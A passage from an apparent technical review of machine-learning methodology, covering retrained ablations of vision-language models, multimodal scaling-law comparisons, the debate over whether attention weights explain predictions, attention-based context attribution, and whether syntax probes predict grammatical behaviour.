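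The best dataset also depended on the test. MSCOCO beat the Open Images narratives by 3.8 points on zero-shot Flickr30k, but after fine-tuning on Flickr30k it was 2.9 points behind.

Cao and colleagues suggested that UNITER did well on language tests because it started from BERT's parameters. Hendricks and colleagues trained the standard model with and without this starting point, and using BERT's parameters lowered its Flickr30k score from 41.9 to 39.7. Retrieving pictures is a different task from those language tests, so this doesn't refute the suggestion, but it shows that starting from BERT doesn't always help.

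### Attention between words and regions

The standard model, like LXMERT, uses coattention, in which words attend to regions and regions attend to words, alternating with attention within each modality. UNITER uses merged attention, a single-stream design. In asymmetric attention, either words attend to regions or regions attend to words, but not both. In modality-specific attention, neither attends to the other, and text and image are combined only in the final matching step.

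| Attention | Flickr30k, zero-shot | Flickr30k, fine-tuned | MSCOCO, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coattention | 41.9 | 59.1 | 21.3 |
| Merged | 40.0 | 57.0 | 19.6 |
| Words attend to regions, 24 heads | 33.6 | 52.5 | 17.0 |
| Regions attend to words, 24 heads | 31.6 | 46.3 | 16.0 |
| Regions attend to words, 12 heads | 31.3 | 48.4 | 16.1 |
| Words attend to regions, 12 heads | 24.4 | 45.1 | 13.8 |
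| Modality-specific | 16.9 | 15.4 | 8.0 |

Attention in both directions between image and text clearly helped, and making a model larger didn't make up for lacking it. A coattention model with one head per layer scored 38.2 and one with a single multimodal layer scored 37.2, both higher than the best asymmetric model. Merged attention and coattention scored similarly, although Cao and colleagues had found that words and image regions mix very differently inside UNITER and LXMERT.

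The 25-point drop for modality-specific attention is probably larger than losing cross-modal attention alone would cause. The simple baseline also lacks cross-modal attention, and it scored 25.4. Fine-tuning on Flickr30k raised every other score in the table by at least 14 points but lowered the score for modality-specific attention, which suggests that something else also went wrong in that variant's training.

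The matching objective may be part of the reason. Hendricks and colleagues also tried a contrastive version, in which the model picks the true pair out of many instead of judging one pair at a time. With 1,024 false pairs, this raised a modality-specific model's score from 15.0 to 19.7. A coattention model with one multimodal layer gained nothing from the contrastive version, though memory limited it to 32 false pairs. So an objective that works well for the standard model can evidently lower a variant's score.

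### Settings that suit only one variant

Removing masked language modelling lowered the model's score from 41.9 to 20.2. Removing masked region modelling lowered it only to 41.1, and raised the MSCOCO score from 21.3 to 22.4. Region modelling therefore seems unnecessary, contrary to what UNITER's developers had found. Frank and colleagues documented the poor quality of the detector's labels, which may explain why region modelling adds so little.

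But Hendricks and colleagues got the 41.1 only after careful tuning. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, from 0.00176 to 0.001, and changed how it declines during training. These changes made a negligible difference to the standard model. If they had trained the variant with the original settings, they might well have concluded that region modelling was essential.

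This problem can affect any retrained ablation. Let S(d, h) be the score of design d with settings h, and suppose that researchers have found the best settings h₀ for the full model. If they use h₀ for every variant, which looks like good experimental control, they measure

S(full, h₀) − S(ablated, h₀)

A designer who would tune whichever model they chose to build needs to know

S(full, h₀) − max S(ablated, h), over all settings h

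The ablated model's best score is at least as high as its score on h₀, so the first difference is never smaller than the second. Apart from chance variation, using the full model's settings for both models can overstate the missing component's usefulness but not understate it. Hendricks and colleagues report no similar tuning for the variant without masked language modelling or for the attention variants. Better settings could narrow the 21.7-point gap but are unlikely to close it.

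Chance variation is the other difficulty. Hendricks and colleagues give one score for each pretraining variant and don't report how much scores vary between seeds. (They average their question-answering results over three initializations, but only the small classifier added for that task was reinitialized.) With five captions for each of 1,000 photographs, the limited size of the test set alone gives a score of 41.9 a standard error of about √(0.419 × 0.581 / 5,000), or 0.7 points, and variation between seeds adds to that. The 0.8 points that region modelling adds are therefore no evidence of a benefit, and the 1.9 points between coattention and merged attention are weak evidence. Coattention also scored higher on the other two tests, but those started from the same two pretraining runs, so one lucky seed could have helped in all three.

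Training with more random seeds would have taken a lot more compute. Each variant ran on 64 Google TPU v3 cores for up to a million steps, with 1,024 image-caption pairs per step. That is up to about a billion pairs, or nearly 380 passes through Conceptual Captions.

### Rankings that change with size

Hendricks and colleagues compared attention types at essentially one model size. *Feature Alignment Determines Fusion Strategy* (2026) counts this among the main weaknesses of earlier comparisons of methods for combining text and images, because it leaves unclear whether the ranking depends on scale. The table above gives slight evidence that it does. With 12 heads, the model whose regions attend to words was 6.9 points ahead of the model whose words attend to regions, but with 24 heads it was 2.0 points behind.

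Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models, most with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, to compare designs across sizes. In their early-fusion models, a single transformer processes text tokens and raw image patches together from the first layer, whereas in the late-fusion models a separate vision encoder processes the image first. The choice between early and late fusion is separate from the choice between coattention and merged attention. Both of those attention variants are closer to late fusion, because a detector processes the image before any word can attend to it.

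For each design, Shukor and colleagues fitted a power law to the lowest loss that any model reached with a given amount of compute C:

L ∝ C^c

The exponent c, which relates loss to compute, was −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion, so ten times as much compute reduces the loss by just under 11% in both cases. Early fusion did slightly better at every model size tested, but the gap shrank as the models grew, from a clear lead at the smallest size to almost a tie at the largest. Longer training had much less effect on the gap.

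The designs also differ in how they should use extra compute. According to the fits, ten times the compute calls for about 3.4 times as many parameters with early fusion and 4.3 times as many with late fusion, with the rest going to training data. If so, early-fusion models will need less compute to run. This difference in scaling is less certain than the loss curves, because the two designs' exponents differ by only 0.11, and resampling the runs gave the underlying exponent a standard deviation of 0.09.

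Tuning matters here too. After fine-tuning, an early-fusion model with about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on a set of visual questions, and its late-fusion counterpart averaged 46.8%. In a separate test of late fusion, reducing the vision encoder's learning rate from a tenth to a hundredth of the normal rate raised average accuracy from 34.84% to 38.77%, a gain nearly five times as large as the difference between the two designs. The same change lowered the pretraining loss by only 0.3%, so researchers who compare losses could easily miss the improvement.

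### A predicted crossover

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, got the opposite ranking for small models. They trained matched models with and without a vision encoder at 11 sizes. The models without one needed more compute to reach the same loss on text about images, about 1.6 times as much at the largest budget, 10²¹ FLOPs. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues used an encoder already trained on images and text, while Shukor and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, small models without an encoder had to learn from raw pixels what the pretrained encoder had already learned.

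The disadvantage shrank with scale, and Chen and colleagues predict that it will disappear. They fitted

L = E + K · C^(−γ)

to each design, where E is a loss that no amount of compute can remove and K and γ are constants. They assumed that E is the same for both designs. The two losses are then equal when

C = (K₁ / K₂)^(1 / (γ₁ − γ₂))

With γ₁ = 0.378 without the encoder and γ₂ = 0.300 with it, the predicted crossover is at 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about six times the largest budget tested. Such predictions are very sensitive to small errors. The exponents differ by 0.078, so the outer exponent in the formula is about 12.8, and a 5% error in K₁ / K₂ would nearly double or halve the predicted compute. Resampling gave an 80% interval of 4.2 × 10²¹ to 10²² FLOPs, which doesn't account for error in the assumed form of the curve.

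The average hides large differences between kinds of material. On science and mathematics, where the pictures are mostly text, symbols and simple diagrams, the models without an encoder had almost caught up already. They were much further behind on photographs and screenshots. On pure text, the two designs were practically equal throughout. An average over text and image data, like the one behind Shukor and colleagues' exponents, can hide such differences. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) also analyses the losses on text and image data separately.

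Chen and colleagues used the same training settings for both designs at each size. If the models without an encoder would do better with other settings, some of their disadvantage comes from tuning, and the real crossover could come earlier.

### When pictures enter training

Two other recent studies use "early" and "late" to describe when in training a model first sees pictures, and their results seem to contradict each other. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* that introducing pictures late gives a lower loss on captions. Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* that the later pictures were introduced, the worse the model did on most visual tasks.

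The studies held different things constant. Liew and colleagues trained every model on the same text and captioned pictures, 56 billion tokens in total, and changed only the order. Han and colleagues trained every model on a trillion tokens in total, and half the data was image data from the point where they introduced pictures. The variant that started on pictures earliest therefore trained on 500 billion tokens of image data, and the one that started latest trained on only 100 billion. The latest variant's poor results could come from seeing pictures later or from seeing fewer of them.

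In Liew and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of late introduction shrank from 0.159 with 300 million parameters to 0.095 with a billion. Their formula, in which the advantage falls with the square root of model size, would give 0.087. The latest schedule ended with a stage that contained no text, and the model's text ability collapsed without any gain on visual benchmarks. With a billion parameters, this schedule had a lower caption loss than the earliest one (0.871 against 0.966) but scored worse on a test of basic visual questions (68.4% against 70.6%), so choosing between them by loss would have led to the wrong schedule for most purposes.

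Design choices also interact. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to write text and generate images, keeping the training settings identical within each comparison. To generate an image, a model starts from noise and removes it in steps. It can learn to predict either the clean image or the direction from the noise towards that image. Predicting the clean image worked better with one image encoder. With another encoder, predicting the clean image made the model much worse at text once Tong and colleagues divided its feed-forward blocks into many small ones. Neither target is better in general, and a study with only one encoder would not have shown this.

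Full experiments of this kind now take far more compute than they did in 2021. In one comparison of training data, Tong and colleagues trained each multimodal variant on about a trillion tokens, with 1.5 billion parameters active per token. By the 6ND rule, each variant took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### What the variants don't explain

In Hendricks and colleagues' results, the standard model scores 41.9. It loses 25.0 points without cross-modal attention and 21.7 without masked language modelling. These losses total 46.7 points, more than the entire score, so the two contributions can't be separate; each depends on the other. Without cross-modal attention, the model loses a route for information and also part of its training signal, because it has to predict hidden words from the caption alone and masked language modelling no longer teaches it how words relate to pictures.

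The scores therefore do not show whether the standard model needs cross-modal attention mainly to learn good representations or also to compare a caption with a photograph after training. Blocking that attention in the trained model would help answer this.

Comparing retrained variants also doesn't show what the attention computes. Hendricks and colleagues give examples in which the coattention model found details, such as a "lime green shirt", that the other variants missed. The model may have matched both the colour and the garment to one region, or only checked that something green and a shirt were somewhere in the picture. Both methods would often find the right photograph. Researchers could distinguish them by testing pairs of photographs in which two people have swapped the colours of their clothes, or by blocking the attention from "green" to the region with the shirt.

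Han and colleagues trained models on web text together with images of a single solid colour. When text and images had separate feed-forward blocks but shared attention, the model's perplexity on text was 0.211 lower than when a model was trained on the text alone. When attention was also separated, so that text and images could not attend to each other, the improvement shrank to 0.045. Han and colleagues suggest that shared attention lets each modality provide context for the other. But a plain coloured square provides hardly any context for a web page, so the benefit must come from something else, perhaps an effect on how the shared parameters develop during training.

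The change both gave each modality its own attention parameters and blocked attention between modalities. Han and colleagues used seed 0 for every run, which makes the runs repeatable but doesn't show whether another seed would change the perplexity by 0.01 or by 0.1.

Measurements inside the variants can suggest explanations. Chen and colleagues noticed that without a vision encoder, the loss on text about images first fell slowly and then dropped sharply. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 was 0.217 before the drop and 0.645 after it. They propose that the image tokens are useless at first, so the text tokens barely attend to them. Because only text predictions count towards the loss, image tokens that get little attention also get almost no training signal. Once they become slightly useful, they attract more attention and improve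 quickly. The measurements fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the image representations improved for another reason and attention rose as a result. Training a variant whose text tokens had to attend to the images from the start could distinguish the two explanations. If Chen and colleagues are right, its loss should drop sooner.

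## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Cao and colleagues used attention weights to argue that UNITER relies more on text than on images, and Chen and colleagues used them to explain a sudden drop in loss. Both arguments depend on the assumption that inputs with large attention weights matter more to the output. In 2019, two pairs of researchers tested this assumption on recurrent text classifiers and drew different conclusions. Their disagreement still matters because much of it was about what an explanation has to achieve, though the numbers are mainly of historical interest now that transformers have replaced such classifiers for most purposes. Their work is also a rare case in which researchers checked an internal measurement by training alternative models.

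### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward from each word to the next. A bidirectional one does this from both ends, so the vector hₜ for word t can contain information about the whole text. A single attention layer then gives the words weights αₜ that add up to 1, and the prediction is

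ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a learned vector and σ converts the result into a probability. With only one weight per word, the weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, and researchers often presented such maps as explanations.

Jain and Wallace argued that if the maps do explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient and leave-one-out importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes very slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out importance is how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for each class in two datasets, film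 reviews from IMDB (negative, positive) and posts from 20 Newsgroups (baseball, hockey).

| Attention compared with | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LSTM | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.08, 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| Gradient, model without recurrence | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.66 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on half. On 20 Newsgroups, they agreed on only slightly more than half.

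Most words in a review are irrelevant, so their order in a ranking is largely noise, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings contain the same noise and still agreed with each other much better. They suspected that the recurrent layer lowered attention's agreement, because the vector for "waste" may also contain information about every other word. The model without recurrence computes each vector from only one word, and its attention agreed much better with the gradient.

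They also expected different weights to give different predictions. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum difference. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", and the model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive with both sets.

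The main exception was a task in which the model had to recognise patients with diabetes from their hospital discharge summaries. When it predicted diabetes, moving the attention elsewhere usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries are almost decisive.

### Training the rivals

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. The prediction depends on the weights only through one number, Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ). An average IMDB review has 179 words. To keep the prediction the same, its 179 weights only have to add up to 1 and give the same weighted sum as before. Those two constraints leave up to 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, and the search started afresh for every review.

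The search therefore shows that the output layer would give nearly the same prediction with other weights, but not that any attention layer would compute those weights. The attention layer's parameters were trained together with the rest of the model, and the same parameters must work for every text. Jain and Wallace also didn't measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so it was unclear whether the differences they found were unusual.

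Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all of which required training models. This took about 250 runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, almost all on one graphics card. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. SST is a collection of short sentences from film reviews, and the anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases.

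| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
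| Simple model, a rival's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

One variant gave every word the same attention weight throughout training. On 20 Newsgroups it scored 0.934, against 0.942 with learned attention, on a test set of only 334 posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped this dataset and another news collection from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This somewhat weakens the case in *Attention is not Explanation*, because 20 Newsgroups had produced that paper's lowest correlations. But as with other retrained ablations, the variant's good score doesn't show that the original model doesn't use its attention weights.

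"Attention is not not Explanation" compares eight models trained with different random seeds. On SST, the models' attention was surprisingly similar. On summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, it varied widely, so the very different weights that the search had found there are less remarkable. But this also means that ordinary training can produce different heat maps for the same text, which weakens the case for reading a heat map as the reason for a prediction.

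**Weights for a simpler model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the LSTM's weights on a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. On all four datasets, the simple model did better with these weights than with weights it had learned itself. They conclude that the weights capture how important a word is, and not just for one model. The weights might also pass the LSTM's prediction to the simple model. The LSTM computes them after processing the whole review, so it could put more weight on favourable words once its vectors indicate a favourable review. The simple model would then benefit even if the weights revealed little about how the LSTM had reached its prediction.

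**A trained rival.** Finally, they trained a complete model to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. For each text, its loss was

TVD(ŷ_rival, ŷ_original) − λ · KL(α_rival ‖ α_original)

TVD is the difference between the predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Unlike the search, training had to produce one set of parameters that worked for every text.

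On IMDB, with λ = 0.001, the rival's attention diverged from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. Its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, and its predictions differed by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a model trained only to copy the predictions. On diabetes, the same λ gave a divergence of 0.646, but F1 fell to 0.690, lower than with uniform attention. The two methods therefore give the same result about which attention is hard to replace, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching text by text greatly exaggerates how easy attention is to replace.

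The simple model did poorly with the rival's weights, and on SST and IMDB it did worse than with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original attention had learned something real about the words. That seems right, but the IMDB rival still classified reviews well using attention weights that didn't help the simple model. Someone shown only its heat maps would have learned little about its decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that anyone hoping for one faithful interpretation should be cautious because such rivals exist.

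### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace assumed that if two very different sets of weights give the same prediction, neither can be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", one model might rely on the first word and a rival on the second, and their different heat maps could both be accurate. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the rival test because nobody can tell whether a rival's attention is deceptive or a legitimate alternative without knowing which explanations are plausible for the text. It adds that a rival trained to copy the original's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns, and therefore similar attention.

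Whether rival attention weights exist depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the training did not produce different attention weights on either task.

In transformers, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, and if there are more vectors than independent directions, some changes to the weights cancel out. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves this, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) shows that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when the input has more tokens than the head has dimensions, such as more than 64 tokens for a 64-dimensional head. The objection to the 2019 search applies here too,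 since a trained model might never compute those other weights. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), a synthetic task had many equivalent solutions, some with attention spread over overlapping positions, but training consistently found the sparse one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found the opposite on another synthetic task, bounded Dyck languages. These consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, up to a fixed depth, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict the next closing bracket, a model needs to know the type of the last bracket still open, so one would expect it to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that did.

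The proof concerns a two-layer transformer whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Suppose that we insert β copies of a matched pair, such as "[]", into the earlier part of a string. The correct next bracket stays the same. Let v be the second attention layer's summed output without the extra pairs, and c the contribution of each pair. The model normalises the sum to a fixed length, which gives

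(v + βc) / ‖v + βc‖

As β grows, this approaches c / ‖c‖ and loses the information in v about which bracket is still open. A model that is correct for strings of every length therefore needs c = 0, so the two brackets in a matched pair must cancel.

This condition leaves a lot of freedom. Uniform attention satisfies it if "[" and its matching "]" contribute opposite vectors. The sum over the string then contains only the unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward block can pick out the deepest one. Wen and colleagues confirmed that models with uniform attention reach over 99% accuracy. They also proved that in models that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, matched pairs must nearly cancel, with an error bound proportional to 1/N.

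They then trained small two-layer models from 40 random starting points, on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. On one string of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they restricted the first layer to bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. The variation in attention between starting points therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the rest of the model has.

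Nobody trained these models to differ, so they are better evidence against uniqueness than the 2019 rivals. But they may solve the task in different ways, in which case their attention should differ. The experiment most weakens explanations that use the attention pattern alone. Examining uniform attention together with the vectors it multiplies reveals a sensible method, even though the attention looks uninformative by itself. Wen and colleagues also found that models whose matched pairs cancelled better were more accurate on much longer strings, which the pattern alone wouldn't suggest.

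### Causes and plausible accounts

A causal explanation of a prediction doesn't have to be unique, but it does have to predict what would happen if something changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines importance scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a given family of interventions within some tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions produce. The second condition covers much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, since no LSTM had been trained to work with weights that its attention layer never computed. Deleting words can also violate this condition.

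Raw attention weights are often a poor guide to what caused a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises an experiment in which Serrano and Smith changed the weights and found that the largest ones often didn't belong to the representations that mattered most. But some individual heads do have the effects their attention suggests. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identified heads in large language models that attend to linguistically related words, and translation improved when that attention increased.

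Plausibility is a weaker standard, which requires only that an explanation be a reasonable story about the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define explanation this way, and that rival weights are then no objection. The appropriate test would be to ask people, which neither 2019 study did. A plausible explanation may be enough to help a reader skim a document, but it reveals very little about causes. *ICE* (2026) compared how well explanations matched human judgement with how faithful they were, for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on a sentence-inference task. It found no correlation (below 0.04 in every case), so looking right is no evidence that a heat map is faithful.

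### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

A current language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and the obvious way to get one score per input is to average them. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces outputs back to malicious texts in a prompt, describes a baseline that does this, averaging the attention from the output's tokens to each text's tokens. *RCStat* (2025) uses only heads selected by a statistical score. Using attention directly gives uneven results. In *ICE*, attention's success rate in faithfulness tests was 86.4% for Llama-3.2 on sentence inference but 44.0% for GPT-2 on film reviews; a rate below 50% counts as misleading.

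Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure what happens when parts of the input are missing, and then learn which heads' attention predicts it. Their method, AT2, gives a source s (a word or sentence in the prompt, for example) the score

score(s) = Σ θₕAₕ(s), summed over all heads h

where Aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, averaged over the generated tokens, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. The small transformer with 144 heads would need 144 coefficients.

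To fit the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and blocked all attention to a random half of the sources, 32 times per example. Each time, they recorded the probability of the model's original response. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of that response. This took about 64,000 forward passes but no retraining of the language model, so AT2 is an internal measurement calibrated by interventions.

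AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the response became. Another checked whether the scores predicted the relative effects of removing random sources. AT2 beat average attention and gradients, and roughly matched a method that fits a separate model to many removals for every new response. It did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention worked poorly. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini stated that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. Average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word in the match report, while AT2 highlighted words related to the statement.

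Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so they seem to describe the model and not just one dataset. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a response takes less than half as long as one forward pass, while getting comparable results from removals alone takes at least 32 passes. Scoring about 2,000 responses with the coefficients therefore saves enough passes to offset the initial 64,000.

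This result fits both sides of the 2019 dispute. Attention contains a lot of information about causes, but nobody could tell which heads to trust without first measuring the effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out two limits. A sum of separate scores misses interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. Attention also supports all the likely next words, so if "cat" has a 50% probability and "dog" 40%, the model will probably attend to evidence for both, even though it outputs only one.

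### When removal is the wrong standard

AT2 learns from removals, so it can be no better than they are. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, consider a prompt with a passage of software documentation that supports the answer. If the model already learned the fact in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score. They fine-tuned models on some of the relevant material and compared how four removal-based methods, not including AT2, ranked the passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. With six passages, as in their dataset, random rankings would agree at about 0.33, so the scores may also have been noisy before fine-tuning.

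Trinh and colleagues count the low score as a failure because the passage still supports the answer. It is a failure if the goal is to check citations, but a low score is correct if the goal is to find what caused the answer, since the model would have given the same answer without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish these two goals and claim to meet only the causal one.

Similar attention weights also don't reliably show that two models depend on the same words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared how deleting parts of yes-or-no questions with supporting text affected different models. Agreement across models in these effects fell from 0.451 for deleted sentences to 0.168 for deleted single words, but agreement in their attention weights hardly changed.

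Direct measurement may also come to need little enough compute that there is less reason to use attention as a substitute. Deleting each of n tokens in turn takes n model runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) instead give each token a setting between 0 (present) and 1 (removed). One backward pass gives the effect of a small change in each token's setting, and they use random directions to estimate how each effect curves as the setting approaches 1. They prove that the number of runs needed for an error of about ε is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is, and that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary forward pass, and the guarantee holds only if the curvature is limited in a precise sense. Their measurements on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with that requirement.

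## Do syntax probes predict grammatical behaviour?

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for, and many have chosen syntax. Linguists had already labelled tens of thousands of sentences with their grammatical structure, and there are good tests of whether a model's output follows grammatical rules. Researchers can therefore check whether models with better probe results also do better on these tests. In a comparison of 32 models, probe results and grammatical performance were almost unrelated.

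### From vectors to a tree

A dependency tree describes a sentence by linking each word except one to another word. In "The dogs near the gate bark", "dogs" links to the verb "bark" and "gate" links to "dogs". The first "The" also links to "dogs", while "near" and the second "the" link to "gate". In the tree, "dogs" is one link from "bark", while "gate" is two links away even though it is next to "bark" in the sentence.

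The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tries to recover these distances from a model's vectors. For words i and j, it predicts the distance

d̂ᵢⱼ = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' representations at some layer and B is a matrix. Training changes only B, using sentences with known trees. On a new sentence, a standard algorithm joins all the words using the links with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of true links that this tree contains, known as UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score). If the probe linked "bark" to "gate" instead of "dogs", it would still score four out of five, or 0.8, although the missing link is the one that settles whether the verb should be "bark" or "barks".

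Tests of grammatical behaviour use the model's output instead. BLiMP, a widely used test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the example "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes on a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

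### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in all contexts. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence, for example. They defined

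selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real labels, but it also scored 92.8% on random labels, so it could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. For dependency links, the random rule attached each word to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones, a selectivity of −0.7.

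Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, but not that it did. Selectivity also depends on the representation, because a probe can memorise a word's label only if it can identify the word from the vector. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. If so, the small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

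Others have objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the control doesn't resemble a linguistic task and rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations, which penalises a probe for complexity as well as error. Belinkov adds that random word labels suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences.

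Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probe results. But even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

### Thirty-two models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict BLiMP scores. Their 32 models had between 14 million and 8 billion parameters and included GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, RoBERTa and T5. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text with dependency trees:

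- the structural probe, with vectors of 256 numbers after multiplication by B;
- an orthogonal version, which rotates the original vector and then rescales each of its numbers;
- a head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word attaches to, so the direction of the link counts too.

For each model, they chose the layer where the structural or head-word probe did best on the newspaper text. They then applied the probes to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and fitted a straight line across the models,

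y = β₀ + β₁x

where x is a model's probe score and y is the share of BLiMP pairs it passes.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with a probe score 10 points higher would pass about 1.3 points more of the pairs. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Adjusted R² estimates the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that the probe accounts for, here 5% at most. (It can be slightly negative because it includes a correction for chance.)

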